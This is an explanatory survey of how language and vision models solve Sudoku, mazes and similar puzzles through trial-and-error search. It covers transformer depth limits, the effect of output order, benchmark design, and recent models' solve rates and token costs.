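# Trial-and-error reasoning by language and vision models on Sudoku, mazes and chess positions

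## What is trial-and-error reasoning, and how do puzzles test it?

Trial-and-error reasoning means proposing a candidate answer, checking it, then keeping, changing or dropping it, and repeating these steps until a candidate passes. A candidate can be a whole answer or part of one, such as a digit in a Sudoku cell, a stretch of route through a maze, or a chess move. People reason this way when they could recognise the right answer but can't see it immediately. Most puzzle-solving programs also work this way, and AI researchers study to what extent their models do. These include language models, which read and write text in small units called tokens, models that read pictures or generate video, and small networks trained on only one kind of puzzle.

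The opposite of trial-and-error reasoning is a single pass, in which a model answers with no chance to revise. Many language models now write out text before they answer, which gives them room to try something and change course. Researchers call this text chain of thought or written reasoning.

The possible choices in a puzzle form a tree. The root is the unsolved puzzle, each branch is a choice, and each node is a partial answer. A depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes before trying another, while a breadth-first search looks at all the first choices, then all the second choices. When a partial answer can no longer lead to a solution, the solver backtracks by returning to an earlier node and taking a different branch. Checking partial answers early saves work because rejecting one also rules out every full answer below it. The search therefore depends on the checker, which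 is whatever judges the candidates. The solver may never find the solution if the checker wrongly rejects a good partial answer, and it has to try every combination if the checker rejects nothing until the end.

### The Game of 24

The Game of 24 is small enough to follow by hand. The player gets four whole numbers between 1 and 13 and must make 24 with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* counts 4! × 4³ = 1,536 ways to order four numbers and put operators between them.

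*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a puzzle in which the solver must make 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each step combines two numbers and puts the result back, until one number is left. Suppose a solver begins with 4 + 9 = 13. This step is legal and has no obvious flaw, but it makes 24 impossible to reach. It leaves 10, 13 and 13. Combining the two 13s gives 26, 0, 169 or 1, none of which makes 24 with the 10. Combining 10 with a 13 gives 23, 3 (or −3), 130, 10/13 or 13/10, none of which makes 24 with the other 13.

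So the solver goes back to the start and tries 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. If it then adds the two 4s, it gets 8 and 10, which is another dead end, but it only has to go back one step. Taking 10 − 4 = 6 instead leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

The mistake in the failed branch was in the first step, but a solver that doesn't look ahead discovers it only at the third. Early mistakes like this are a major problem for language models. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, write out its steps in order on 100 fairly hard games, about 60% of the attempts could no longer succeed after the first equation.

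### Deduction and guessing in Sudoku

A Sudoku is a 9×9 grid with some digits filled in. The player completes it so that every row, column and 3×3 box holds each digit from 1 to 9 once. An empty cell's candidate set is the digits that don't yet appear in its row, column or box.

The computer scientist Peter Norvig explains the search with a 4×4 version in his essay *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle Quickly*. The digits here run from 1 to 4 and the boxes are 2×2:

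```
. . | . 4
4 . | 3 .
----+----
. 4 | . .
. 2 | 4 1
```

Nine cells are empty, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 ways to fill them. The bottom-left cell must be 3 because its row already has 1, 2 and 4. Fixing that cell eliminates three quarters of the possibilities. The opening clues leave 1, 2 and 3 as candidates for the top-left cell. If the solver guesses 1, the cell diagonally below it has no candidates left, because 1 is now in its box, 2 is in its column, and 3 and 4 are in its row. The solver must erase the 1 and try again. A simple program that fills cells in order detects the problem only when it reaches that cell, three levels further down the search tree. A better program checks all the empty cells after each placement and backtracks as soon as one has no candidates.

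It is better still not to guess here. The diagonal cell must be 1, because its row and column rule out every other digit. Placing the 1 there rules out 1 for the top-left cell, and placing the 3 in the bottom-left corner rules out 3, so the top-left cell must be 2. Every other cell can be filled in the same way. This method, called constraint propagation, removes values that the rules already exclude, then uses each result to remove more. The Sudoku literature calls its two simplest moves naked singles and hidden singles. A naked single is a cell with only one possible digit. A hidden single is a digit with only one possible cell in some row, column or box, even if that cell still seems to have other options.

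On one 9×9 puzzle with 17 clues, Norvig's plain backtracking program took 3 minutes 45 seconds. Checking after every placement for cells with no possible digit cut the time to 43 seconds, and propagation cut it to 0.16 seconds.

On hard puzzles, propagation eventually stops making progress, and the solver has to guess. It usually picks the cell with the fewest candidates, because a guess between two digits is right half the time. It tries one digit, propagates the consequences, and removes the digit if it leads to a contradiction.

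### What makes a puzzle hard

The number of blank cells is a poor guide to a Sudoku's difficulty. A puzzle needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution, so 17-clue puzzles have the most blanks a proper Sudoku can have, yet many of them are easy. *Nerd Sniped*, by the programmer t-dillon, reports that naked and hidden singles alone finish 45% of a list of about 49,000 such puzzles. With so few clues, each has to add information that the others do not, and deductions tend to follow quickly. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (Williams, 2026) uses 64 puzzles from a list of exceptionally hard ones. These have between 21 and 26 clues, and so fewer blanks, but none has a single at the start. Good solvers average over 100 guesses per puzzle on the hard list, against one or two on the 17-clue list.

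The number of guesses is the better measure because it counts what deduction could not settle, but it still depends on the solver. On the 17-clue puzzles, t-dillon's most basic program made 22 million guesses per puzzle, while good solvers made one or two. On another list, choosing the most constrained cell first cut the basic program's average from about 1.4 million guesses to 647. Williams found that even renaming the digits of a Sudoku, which leaves the puzzle logically unchanged, can change the work required. For one puzzle and one mathematical formulation, proving the solution unique took anywhere from 0 to 15,563 solver steps, depending on how the digits were named.

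Puzzles with higher difficulty ratings are also not always harder for neural networks. In *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026), a network solved some puzzles with extreme difficulty ratings and failed on some with lower ones. A guess count is reasonable for comparing collections of puzzles but much less reliable for predicting whether a given model will solve a given grid.

Ordinary computer programs handle all of these puzzles easily, so nobody needs a language model for them. A faster version of Norvig's program averaged 184 microseconds per puzzle over 138,182 Sudokus, with a median search tree of 6 nodes and a maximum of 6,724. On the hardest list that t-dillon tested, good solvers make around 270 to 370 guesses per puzzle and still finish in under a fifth of a millisecond. Small mazes and the Game of 24 are even easier, and chess programs have long outplayed people. The puzzles are useful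 for studying how a model finds an answer without being given the algorithm, because the right answer is known or computable, the difficulty is adjustable, and a researcher can see exactly where an attempt went wrong.

### What a checker can see

The three families of puzzle differ in how much a check reveals.

In Sudoku, a broken rule shows up within a single row, column or box. Two 7s in the same row are wrong whatever the rest of the grid looks like. A full grid is correct if it keeps the original clues and none of the 27 rows, columns and boxes repeats a digit. But a digit can break no rule when it is placed and still make the puzzle impossible to solve. The contradiction may not appear until twenty cells later.

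It is easy to check that a maze route is valid: every step must go to a neighbouring open cell, and the last cell must be the goal. But most maze tests ask for the shortest route, and a model can't tell whether a shorter one exists just by checking its own route for walls. It has to search the maze. The standard method is breadth-first search, which marks every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. So proving that a route is shortest generally takes about as much work as finding it.

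The rules of chess are enough to check that a move is legal, but judging whether it is good requires considering the opponent's replies. In a puzzle that asks for mate in two, the first move is right only if every possible reply allows mate on the next move. If each side has 30 legal moves, checking one first move can mean going through 30 replies and up to 900 continuations. Many positions have no forced mate, and the practical way to check a move in those is with a chess engine, a program that searches many moves ahead and scores the resulting positions. A model without an engine has to work out the replies itself, and it can mistake a bad move for a good one if it overlooks a strong reply.

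### Where the loop runs

A model can propose, check and revise within its written reasoning. It writes down a candidate, checks it itself, and writes another if it finds a conflict. The abandoned attempt stays in the text that the model reads as it continues.

A program around the model can also run the loop. In Tree of Thoughts, a program prompts the model to propose possible next steps and rate them, then keeps the most promising. In other setups, the model may act in an environment, such as a simulated maze that blocks steps into walls. Outside feedback is information about a candidate that comes from something other than the model.

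Finally, the loop can run inside the network. A recurrent solver applies the same layers repeatedly to improve an internal answer, without writing out any steps. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 27 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model has.

How to interpret a result depends on which arrangement produced it. If a program stores the search tree and decides where to return to, a solved puzzle is weak evidence that the model could have backtracked unaided. A recurrent solver produces no text to read, so researchers have to infer its process from the network's intermediate states.

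### How researchers keep score

The main measure is the solve rate, the share of puzzles that a model answers completely correctly. Cell accuracy, the share of individual cells that it gets right, is a much easier standard. If a model filled 60 blanks with 99% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would complete only 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, of its grids correctly. At 95% accuracy per cell, it would complete under 5% correctly. Real errors cluster, so the figures will differ, but a model can have high cell accuracy and still solve almost no puzzles.

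Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, whether or not the model can tell which. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and a model that is right 4% of the time reaches about 34% at k = 10. How much this is worth depends on the checker. For Sudoku a few lines of code will pick out the correct grid, so pass@10 is a result that a user could actually get. For a chess move it may take an engine to choose among the ten. The measure also makes failures more telling. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with 175 million parameters, after training on a million examples, stayed below 20% on 30×30 mazes even with 64 tries each.

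Abstention is declining to answer. If a model attempts 40 out of 100 puzzles and gets 30 right, its solve rate is 30% and its accuracy on the puzzles it attempted is 75%. A reader needs both figures. Abstaining is often better than giving a wrong answer, since a wrong grid that looks finished can mislead someone.

Evaluations also need to measure how much a model writes. Tokens per solve is the total number of tokens a model writes across all the puzzles, including those it fails, divided by the number it solves. At 20,000 tokens a puzzle and a solve rate of 25%, each solution takes 80,000 tokens. Averaging over only the solved puzzles would leave out most of those tokens. Many language models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they may write, so a solve rate is incomplete without the setting and the token count.

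### Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard

Wang and colleagues introduced two test sets that much of the later work relies on. They built Sudoku-Extreme because the older collections were too easy. The popular Kaggle set, for example, can be solved with elementary techniques and no guessing. They measured difficulty by counting the backtracks made by t-dillon's solver, tdoku. Sudoku-Extreme averages 22 backtracks per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a recent collection of handmade puzzles.

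The set is slightly easier than its name suggests. About 27% of the puzzles in the pool it was drawn from came from easy collections, so a low score above zero may come from solving only those. The standard version has 1,000 training puzzles, and *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 422,786 test puzzles. Under the usual protocol, which *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) follows, each training puzzle comes with 1,000 altered copies, made by changes such as swapping digits throughout, so a network trains on about a million grids. Wang and colleagues kept altered copies of training puzzles out of the test set.

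Some results come from only part of the test set. *Equilibrium Reasoners* also uses a random sample of 2,048 puzzles, and *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) reports on a fixed 1,000. With 1,000 puzzles and a solve rate near 50%, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way, so small gaps between methods may be due to chance.

Maze-Hard has 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes on 30×30 grids, all with a shortest path longer than 110 steps. Wang and colleagues count a route as correct if it is valid and as short as possible. A maze can have several shortest routes, but the data set stores only one. *Flow Reasoning Models* points out that a scorer requiring an exact match with the stored route will mark the others wrong. *Equilibrium Reasoners* introduced a replacement, Maze-Unique, in which each maze has exactly one solution.

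Path length also may not reflect how much trial and error a maze requires, since a long path can have few plausible wrong turns. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examined the network from Wang and colleagues on both tasks and found that, when it solved a maze, it nearly always had the answer within its earliest rounds of computation. It reached Sudoku solutions in a more complicated way. Maze-Hard therefore looks easier than Sudoku-Extreme, at least for that network, and a good score on it is weaker evidence of search.

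## Why do models that answer in a single pass fail on hard puzzles?

A model that answers in a single pass can fail on a hard puzzle for several reasons. Its network may have too few layers to work out the answer. It may have to write the digits of a Sudoku in an order that puts hard ones first. Or training may have failed to produce a good method that the network could carry out. These causes have different remedies, and a low score alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

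### A fixed number of steps

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position collects information from the positions before it and computes a new list. Only later layers can use the result, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another in a single pass. A longer prompt gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but no extra layers.

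Writing gets around this limit. After the last layer, the model outputs one token, adds it to the text and runs all its layers again. A model that writes 1,000 tokens runs its layers 1,000 times, and each run can use the tokens from earlier runs.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured the limit with a task that amounts to following a list of rotations. The object has 60 possible orientations, and the network must name its final one. Small transformers that wrote no intermediate steps tracked about 8 rotations with 2 layers, 30 with 4 and 110 with 8. Transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced that text with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Filler adds positions but carries no intermediate results from one run of the network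 to the next.

### What the theory proves

Computer scientists describe the single-pass limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth is the same for every input length and their size grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning in this class.

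Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing adds. For an input of n tokens:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Also anything that requires tracking a fixed set of states, such as the rotation task |
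| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

Deciding whether a network of points contains a path from one point to another is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰, and solving a maze is a version of it. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model can solve this problem if it writes a number of tokens proportional to n².

Feng, Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). A transformer of fixed depth that answers directly has to grow in size faster than any power of the problem's length, but five layers of constant width are enough if it writes out the intermediate steps. The researchers also trained small transformers on a million examples of each of four tasks. Three-layer models that wrote out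 their steps were almost perfect, while models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, even with five layers.

The negative results depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. They also concern inputs of unlimited size. For each network depth, there is an input length beyond which the network must get at least one input wrong, but the theorems don't give that length for a particular model or the share of inputs it would miss. A 9×9 Sudoku has a fixed size, so we can infer very little from these results about whether a given network can solve a given grid.

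The number of layers a transformer needs to tell whether two points are connected grows slowly with the number of points. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes a transformer that first records which points are one step apart, then uses those records to find points up to two steps apart, then four, then eight. Each doubling takes two layers. With 32 layers, the method handles any network of up to 128 points, and by the same formula 38 layers would cover all 900 cells of a 30×30 maze. But it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, or 729 million for that maze. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

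Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no method can solve every such puzzle in polynomial time. This limit applies even to a transformer that writes a polynomial amount of text.

### Why the order of the digits matters

A model that writes out a full Sudoku grid runs its layers many times, once for each token, but it can still fail on the first blank. In the 4×4 puzzle from the previous section, the first blank is the top-left cell, which is easy only once two other cells are filled. A model that writes row by row must fill the top-left cell first, so it has to deduce the other two inside its layers or guess. It can't go back to correct a wrong guess, and the mistake can cause errors in later digits that would have been easy.

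Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, tested how much the order of the cells matters. They trained an 8-layer transformer with 42 million parameters on 1.8 million Sudokus. The model wrote each cell as a row, a column and a digit, so it could fill the grid in any order. When the training answers ran from top left to bottom right, the model got 58.64% of cells right but solved only 7.2% of whole puzzles. With a random order, it solved about 1%. When the answers followed the order in which a conventional solver had filled the cells, easiest first, it solved 87.18%.

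The network had the same depth each time, so depth can't explain the gap. In the solver's order, each new digit usually needed only a short deduction from what was already on the board. The order also affected what the model learned, as Shah and colleagues found when they let the solver pick the next cell and asked the model only for the digit. The model trained on solver order then got 99.02% of cells right, up from 94.23%, so most of its mistakes had come from choosing the wrong cell to fill next. The model trained on random order improved by only about three points, to 54.57%, because it hadn't learned the deductions well enough to fill in the cells the solver picked.

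The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the network's internal activations. From these it recovered the set of digits still possible in each cell, and the sets matched the solver's. The network's training data contained only cells and digits, with no lists of candidates. The probe shows that the activations contained this information, but not that the network used it to choose digits.

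The 87.18% result was strong for its time. When the same researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro four solved examples before each new puzzle, neither model solved any of the 3,000 puzzles. But the researchers kept only Sudokus that seven standard strategies can solve without guessing, so the result measures learned deduction, not trial and error. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) reports 32.57% on a harder set for a model of the same size trained with the ordering information.

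That paper reported better results with a masked diffusion model, which doesn't have to write from left to right. The model starts with all the blanks hidden, predicts them together, keeps its most confident predictions and predicts the rest again. It beat the left-to-right models even when they had learned from the solver's order. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) kept one trained diffusion model and changed only the order in which it filled the cells. The model solved 76.6% of puzzles with an order based on human solving logic and 91.8% with an order learned by a small added network. The learned order tended to start with naked singles, which are cells with only one possible digit.

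The effect is smaller on easier puzzles. In *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026), which revealed 30% of the blanks in advance, a network that followed a solver's order got 98.60% of digits right at one point in training, compared with 96.46% for row order. Models can still learn to answer directly in row order. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a left-to-right model with 8 billion parameters, learned to output finished grids without reasoning. It scored 0 for the first few passes through the training data and 55 after 50 passes, and it learned much more slowly than a diffusion model.

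### A language model trained on Sudoku-Extreme

In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, directly on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme for 16 passes. The model read each grid as a string of 81 characters and had to reply with only the 81 digits of the solution, row by row.

To check that the set-up worked, the researchers also made easier puzzles by blanking a fixed number of cells at random in finished grids. They trained a separate copy of the model for each number of blanks and sampled 32 answers for each of 256 test puzzles.

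| Blank cells | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, random | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 4, random | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| 8, random | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| 16, random | 55.9% | 71.9% |
| 32, random | 8.7% | 16.4% |
| Natural puzzles (45–64 blanks) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Extra attempts helped less than one might expect from the pass@1 column. If the 32 answers to each puzzle were independent and each had an 8.7% chance of being correct, about 95% of the 32-blank puzzles would have at least one correct answer. Only 16.4% did, so the model was failing the same puzzles repeatedly. More samples don't help much when the model assigns almost no probability to the right digits.

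The number of blanks doesn't fully explain the zero score on natural puzzles. If errors are independent, a score of 8.7% on grids with 32 blanks means about 93% accuracy per blank. At that rate, about 1.4% of answers to grids with 56 blanks would be correct, which is more than 100 of the 8,192 answers drawn, but none were. Sudoku-Extreme puzzles need long chains of deduction and often guesses, while a cell blanked at random usually has plenty of filled cells around it.

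Malformed answers can't be the main reason the model fails on natural puzzles. By the end of training, 55% of its answers were something other than one 81-digit string, but only 0.6% were malformed after six training passes, when it also solved none. Across all eight checkpoints tested, it solved only one puzzle, at one checkpoint.

The experiment used one small model, one random seed and no altered copies of the training puzzles, so it doesn't show that every language model would score zero after this kind of training. The 1,000 puzzles were enough to train a different design. A recurrent solver from the same paper, combined with a search, solved 96.54% of natural test puzzles after training on 1,000 puzzles without altered copies.

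### Can a transformer learn to search?

A maze is a graph, a set of points joined by connections, so mazes can be used to study this question without Sudoku's rules. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), by Saparov and colleagues, trained transformers to search graphs, and they learned to do so when the training examples had the right distribution. The researchers found that the trained network stored, for each point, the set of other points that could be reached from it. Each layer merged these sets, so the distance covered could grow exponentially with the number of layers. This is close to the doubling method in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, except that the network learned it during training.

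The transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and making the models bigger didn't help. They still struggled on large graphs when they could write intermediate steps. So the extra steps, which remove a limit in theory, may not help a model that hasn't learned to use them. A follow-up, *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), found that success also depends on the kind of graph. However, its models learned a graph's connections from separate training examples, whereas a model solving a new maze has to read them from the prompt.

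The usual way of training language models can hinder them on hard puzzles. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), by Bachmann and Nagarajan, used a graph in which several arms lead out from one starting point. The model receives the list of connections, the start and the goal, and must write out the arm that leads to the goal. The only real decision is which arm to take, because after the first step the model just follows connections.

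In standard training, the model sees the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict the next one. Because it is given the correct first step, it can get every later token right by finding the next connection. It learns that shortcut and gets very little help with the one token that requires looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) recounts that the three models Bachmann and Nagarajan tested did no better than picking an arm at random, even with two arms and short paths.

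Writing the path backwards, from the goal to the start, removed the difficulty. Each point on an arm has only one neighbour in that direction, so the network never has to choose between branches. The network could therefore learn the task with ordinary next-token training, and it had failed earlier because of the order of the output. Reversing the route helps less in an ordinary maze, because there are junctions near the goal too.

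Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried training without showing the model the correct earlier tokens, which worked only some of the time. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) uses the same graphs to test models that learn to predict several future tokens at once. Shah and colleagues offered their Sudoku results as a counterexample to the broader worry about next-token training, since their model learned from ordinary next-token prediction without ever seeing a record of the solver's search. The two findings are compatible because the solver's order broke each puzzle into small deductions, while the whole difficulty of the arm graph is in predicting the first token.

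### Separating the causes

The best evidence that depth matters on Sudoku-Extreme comes from another comparison by Davis and colleagues. They trained two networks that each had 3.2 million parameters and ran every layer only once per call. A search program called each network repeatedly, so the scores aren't single-pass results. The network with 16 narrow layers solved 99.69% of puzzles, and the network with 4 wide layers solved 61.45%. The deeper network also made much more progress per call, needing about 7 calls per solved puzzle compared with 111 for the shallow one.

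Large language models often fail on problems that they have enough layers to solve. He and colleagues described the rotation task in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, none scored above 3%, even on lists of four rotations, while a 4-layer network trained for the task could follow about 30 rotations. The Qwen3 models did just as badly on related tasks that a single pass can, in theory, solve at any length. Depth can't explain those failures, so the models probably never learned in training to do this calculation without writing.

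With enough suitable training examples, a network can solve puzzles in a single pass even when a simple solver would have to guess. Davis and colleagues tested this on Snowflake Sudoku, a variant with hexagons of six cells, using only puzzles that naked and hidden singles can't finish. Their network predicted all the cells at once, so the order of writing them didn't matter. It solved 88.9% of puzzles after training on 1,000, 97.6% after 2,000 and 99.3% after 3,957. These puzzles are much easier than Sudoku-Extreme, and the network was fairly deep because it repeated its 4 layers 16 times within the pass. It also did poorly on unfamiliar sizes, solving only 3.3% of puzzles with 10 hexagons after training on those with 4 to 6. Similarly, networks trained on a chess engine's evaluations can play at expert level without search.

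The causes of some failures are therefore fairly clear. A small transformer loses track of a long list of rotations because it has too few steps. The order of the output explains most of the gap between 7.2% and 87.18% in Shah and colleagues' experiment, and it turned the arm graph from a trivial task into one that models couldn't learn with standard training. Large models fail at four rotations, and the Snowflake network breaks down on bigger puzzles, because of their training.

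Qwen3.5-0.8B's score of zero on Sudoku-Extreme is harder to explain. The model had to write its answer row by row, had only 1,000 training examples, and could not write out any working before the first digit. Training it to fill in the same puzzles in a solver's order would show how much the row-by-row order contributed to the failure, and adding worked steps before the answer would show how much the lack of working did.

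## How much does written reasoning add on Sudoku and mazes, and what does it cost?

On small mazes, a modest amount of written reasoning can take a model from failing most of them to solving nearly all. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of 100 maze pictures with its reasoning switched off, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium effort. Hard Sudokus require far more reasoning. The leading models of October 2026 solved between 44% and 68% of a sample from Sudoku-Extreme, and wrote roughly 19,000 to 51,000 tokens per puzzle.

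### The same model at different efforts

The maze figures come from *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026), which tested 19 combinations of model and effort setting on MazeBench, a set of 110 computer-generated maze pictures. The grids range from 5×5 to 20×20 cells. Some are almost empty, some have walls in up to 55% of the available cells, and some add traps that also block the way. In 31 of the mazes, no route reaches the goal. The ten 20×20 mazes form a separate, harder group, so the main scores are out of 100.

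The model has to report whether the goal can be reached, how long the shortest route is, and the route itself as a list of moves. It can't run code or use other tools. A maze counts as solved only if all three answers are right.

The scorer accepts a shortest route only if it is on a stored list, which holds at most 50 routes. An empty 9×9 grid has 12,870 shortest routes between opposite corners, so the scorer may reject correct answers on open grids. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 solved all 16 mazes in the group that combines large grids, dense walls and traps. Its four misses all came from the groups that vary grid size and wall density, which include the more open grids, so its true score may be slightly above 96.

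| Model and effort | Solved, of 100 | Tokens per solve | Seconds per maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, none | 15 | 668 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5, low | 92 | 1,096 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 96 | 2,172 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4, none | 12 | 782 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 85 | 1,710 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 91 | 2,913 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, none | 8 | 1,427 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low | 49 | 3,105 | 7.3 |
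| GPT-5.4-mini, medium | 51 | 9,872 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low | 31 | 13,189 | 29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium | 29 | 17,239 | 39.7 |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 wrote about 100 tokens per maze, little more than the answer itself. It solved 15 mazes, but 8 of them were in a control group of empty or nearly empty mazes with straight routes. On the other 92 mazes, it solved 7 with reasoning off and 84 at low reasoning effort.

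Nearly all of that gain came with low effort. Compared with no reasoning, the model solved 77 more mazes and used about 91,000 more tokens over the whole set, or roughly 1,200 per extra maze. Going from low to medium effort used another 108,000 tokens and solved 4 more mazes, or 27,000 tokens per extra maze. For GPT-5.4-mini, the same step used about 175,000 tokens per extra maze. The gains from medium effort are small enough to be partly luck, since the scores come from one pass through 100 mazes.

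Reasoning helped a great deal with mazes that have no route. Without it, GPT-5.4 wrongly labelled the goal reachable in 25 of the 28 such mazes in the main set. In one group of only such mazes, it solved 1 of 14 with no reasoning, 12 at low effort and 13 at medium. To establish that a maze has no route, a solver has to follow every opening from the start until none is left, which is hard to do without keeping track of where it has been.

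Reasoning effort labels mean different things at different companies. Claude Opus 4.6 with its thinking mode off still wrote about 900 tokens per maze, because it reasoned in its visible answer. Google's Gemini models always reason, and they ran at their default settings, with Gemini 3.1 Pro solving 79 mazes at 9,250 tokens per solve. So comparisons within one OpenAI model are much better evidence about reasoning than comparisons between companies.

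### Copying the picture, then trying routes

In their visible reasoning, the models copied the picture into rows of text, marking each cell as open or wall, then tried routes through the copy. On one 8×8 maze, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote out the rows, tried a route and found it blocked by a wall. It then counted 11 moves on another route, considered one with 15, and kept the 11-move route.

Rodríguez Salgado describes this as breadth-first search in prose, but in the trace the model seems to try whole routes and compare their lengths, which doesn't guarantee finding the shortest one.

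OpenAI's models don't show their full reasoning, so the evidence that they work the same way is less direct. Their scores rise with the number of tokens. The other evidence comes from a prompt that forbade text grids and step-by-step search and asked the model to trace the path by eye, as a person would. GPT-5.4 at low effort solved 17 of 20 mazes with this prompt and 19 with the usual one. It may have kept its method or switched to one that worked about as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose reasoning is visible, still began mapping the walls row by row when given this prompt.

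GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved only 4 of the ten 20×20 mazes: the three with no route and one of the seven with a route. Rodríguez Salgado attributes the collapse to the limit of 8,192 output tokens, arguing that the search no longer fits within it. The six failures only partly support this explanation. Two hit the limit. In another, the model wrongly declared that a maze with a 41-step route had none. In the other three, it gave the correct length but a route that the scorer rejected. The model may have made a mistake while writing out the moves, or the maze may have had more shortest routes than the scorer had stored. A rerun with a higher limit would show how many of the six failures were due to lack of room.

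### When the model searches the wrong maze

Extra reasoning did not help the Claude models on these maze images. Opus 4.7 solved 31 mazes at low effort and 29 at medium effort, which used 22% more tokens. Sonnet 4.6 solved 6 with no thinking and 2 at low effort, and Opus 4.6 solved 4 in both settings.

Most of the trouble came from misreading the picture. In each of three examples, Opus 4.6 counted two extra rows and two extra columns, taking a 5×5 grid for 7×7, an 8×8 for 10×10 and a 9×9 for 11×11. The 9×9 maze had no route, but the model found a 14-step route in its miscounted copy, which ran through walls. Further checking against the copy could not have exposed the mistake, because the copy itself was wrong.

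To measure how much reading the maze from a picture mattered, Rodríguez Salgado gave two Claude models the correct grid as text instead. At low effort, Opus 4.7 then solved 90 of 100 mazes, up from 31, and used 2,285 tokens per solve, down from 13,189. Sonnet 4.6 at low effort solved 80 with text and 2 with pictures. The published comparison instead uses the 6 mazes Sonnet solved from pictures with no thinking, so it changes both the input format and the amount of thinking.

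So Opus 4.7 could search mazes of this size about as well as GPT-5.4, and its low score on pictures is weak evidence of how well it can plan a route. OpenAI's models were not tested this way. Rodríguez Salgado argues that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 read the pictures well even without reasoning, because both solved all eight mazes in the control group. But those mazes have almost no walls, so solving them shows that a model can find the start and the goal, and is much weaker evidence that it can place 30 walls correctly without writing them down. Some of GPT-5.5's jump from 15 to 92 may therefore come from reading the picture more carefully rather than from better search.

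### Leading models on Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard

Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard are given as text, so misreading a picture can't explain failures. Davis and colleagues tested leading language models on both sets twice in 2026, with no worked examples and no training on the puzzles.

In April, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each attempted 200 puzzles from each set and solved none. In October, three newer models attempted the first 50 puzzles from each set. The October runs used high reasoning effort, with at most 100,000 output tokens and one hour per puzzle.

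| Model, October 2026 | Sudoku-Extreme solved | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Maze-Hard solved | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 28,336 | $1.42 | 26% | 11,906 | $0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 50,794 | $1.02 | 26% | 14,319 | $0.29 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 18,797 | $0.19 | 12% | 11,457 | $0.12 |

Newer models surely account for part of the rise from zero to 68% in six months, but the two rounds don't match well enough to say how much. They used different models and samples, and Davis and colleagues state the effort level and limits for October but not for April.

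Results on Snowflake Sudoku, the small hexagonal variant, also give reason to doubt the April zeros. The same three models scored 0 on it, using puzzles from an early version of the generator that didn't filter out easy puzzles and even included some with extra clues. The researchers later rated unfiltered puzzles of the same sizes from a newer generator, and between 41% and 96% of them, depending on size, needed only naked and hidden singles. GPT-5.4 solved 91 of 100 maze pictures in March, so it should be able to solve some puzzles that easy. Its score of zero suggests that the April runs allowed little reasoning, or that something else about the set-up interfered. Running GPT-5.4 again under the October settings would show whether the April set-up was the cause.

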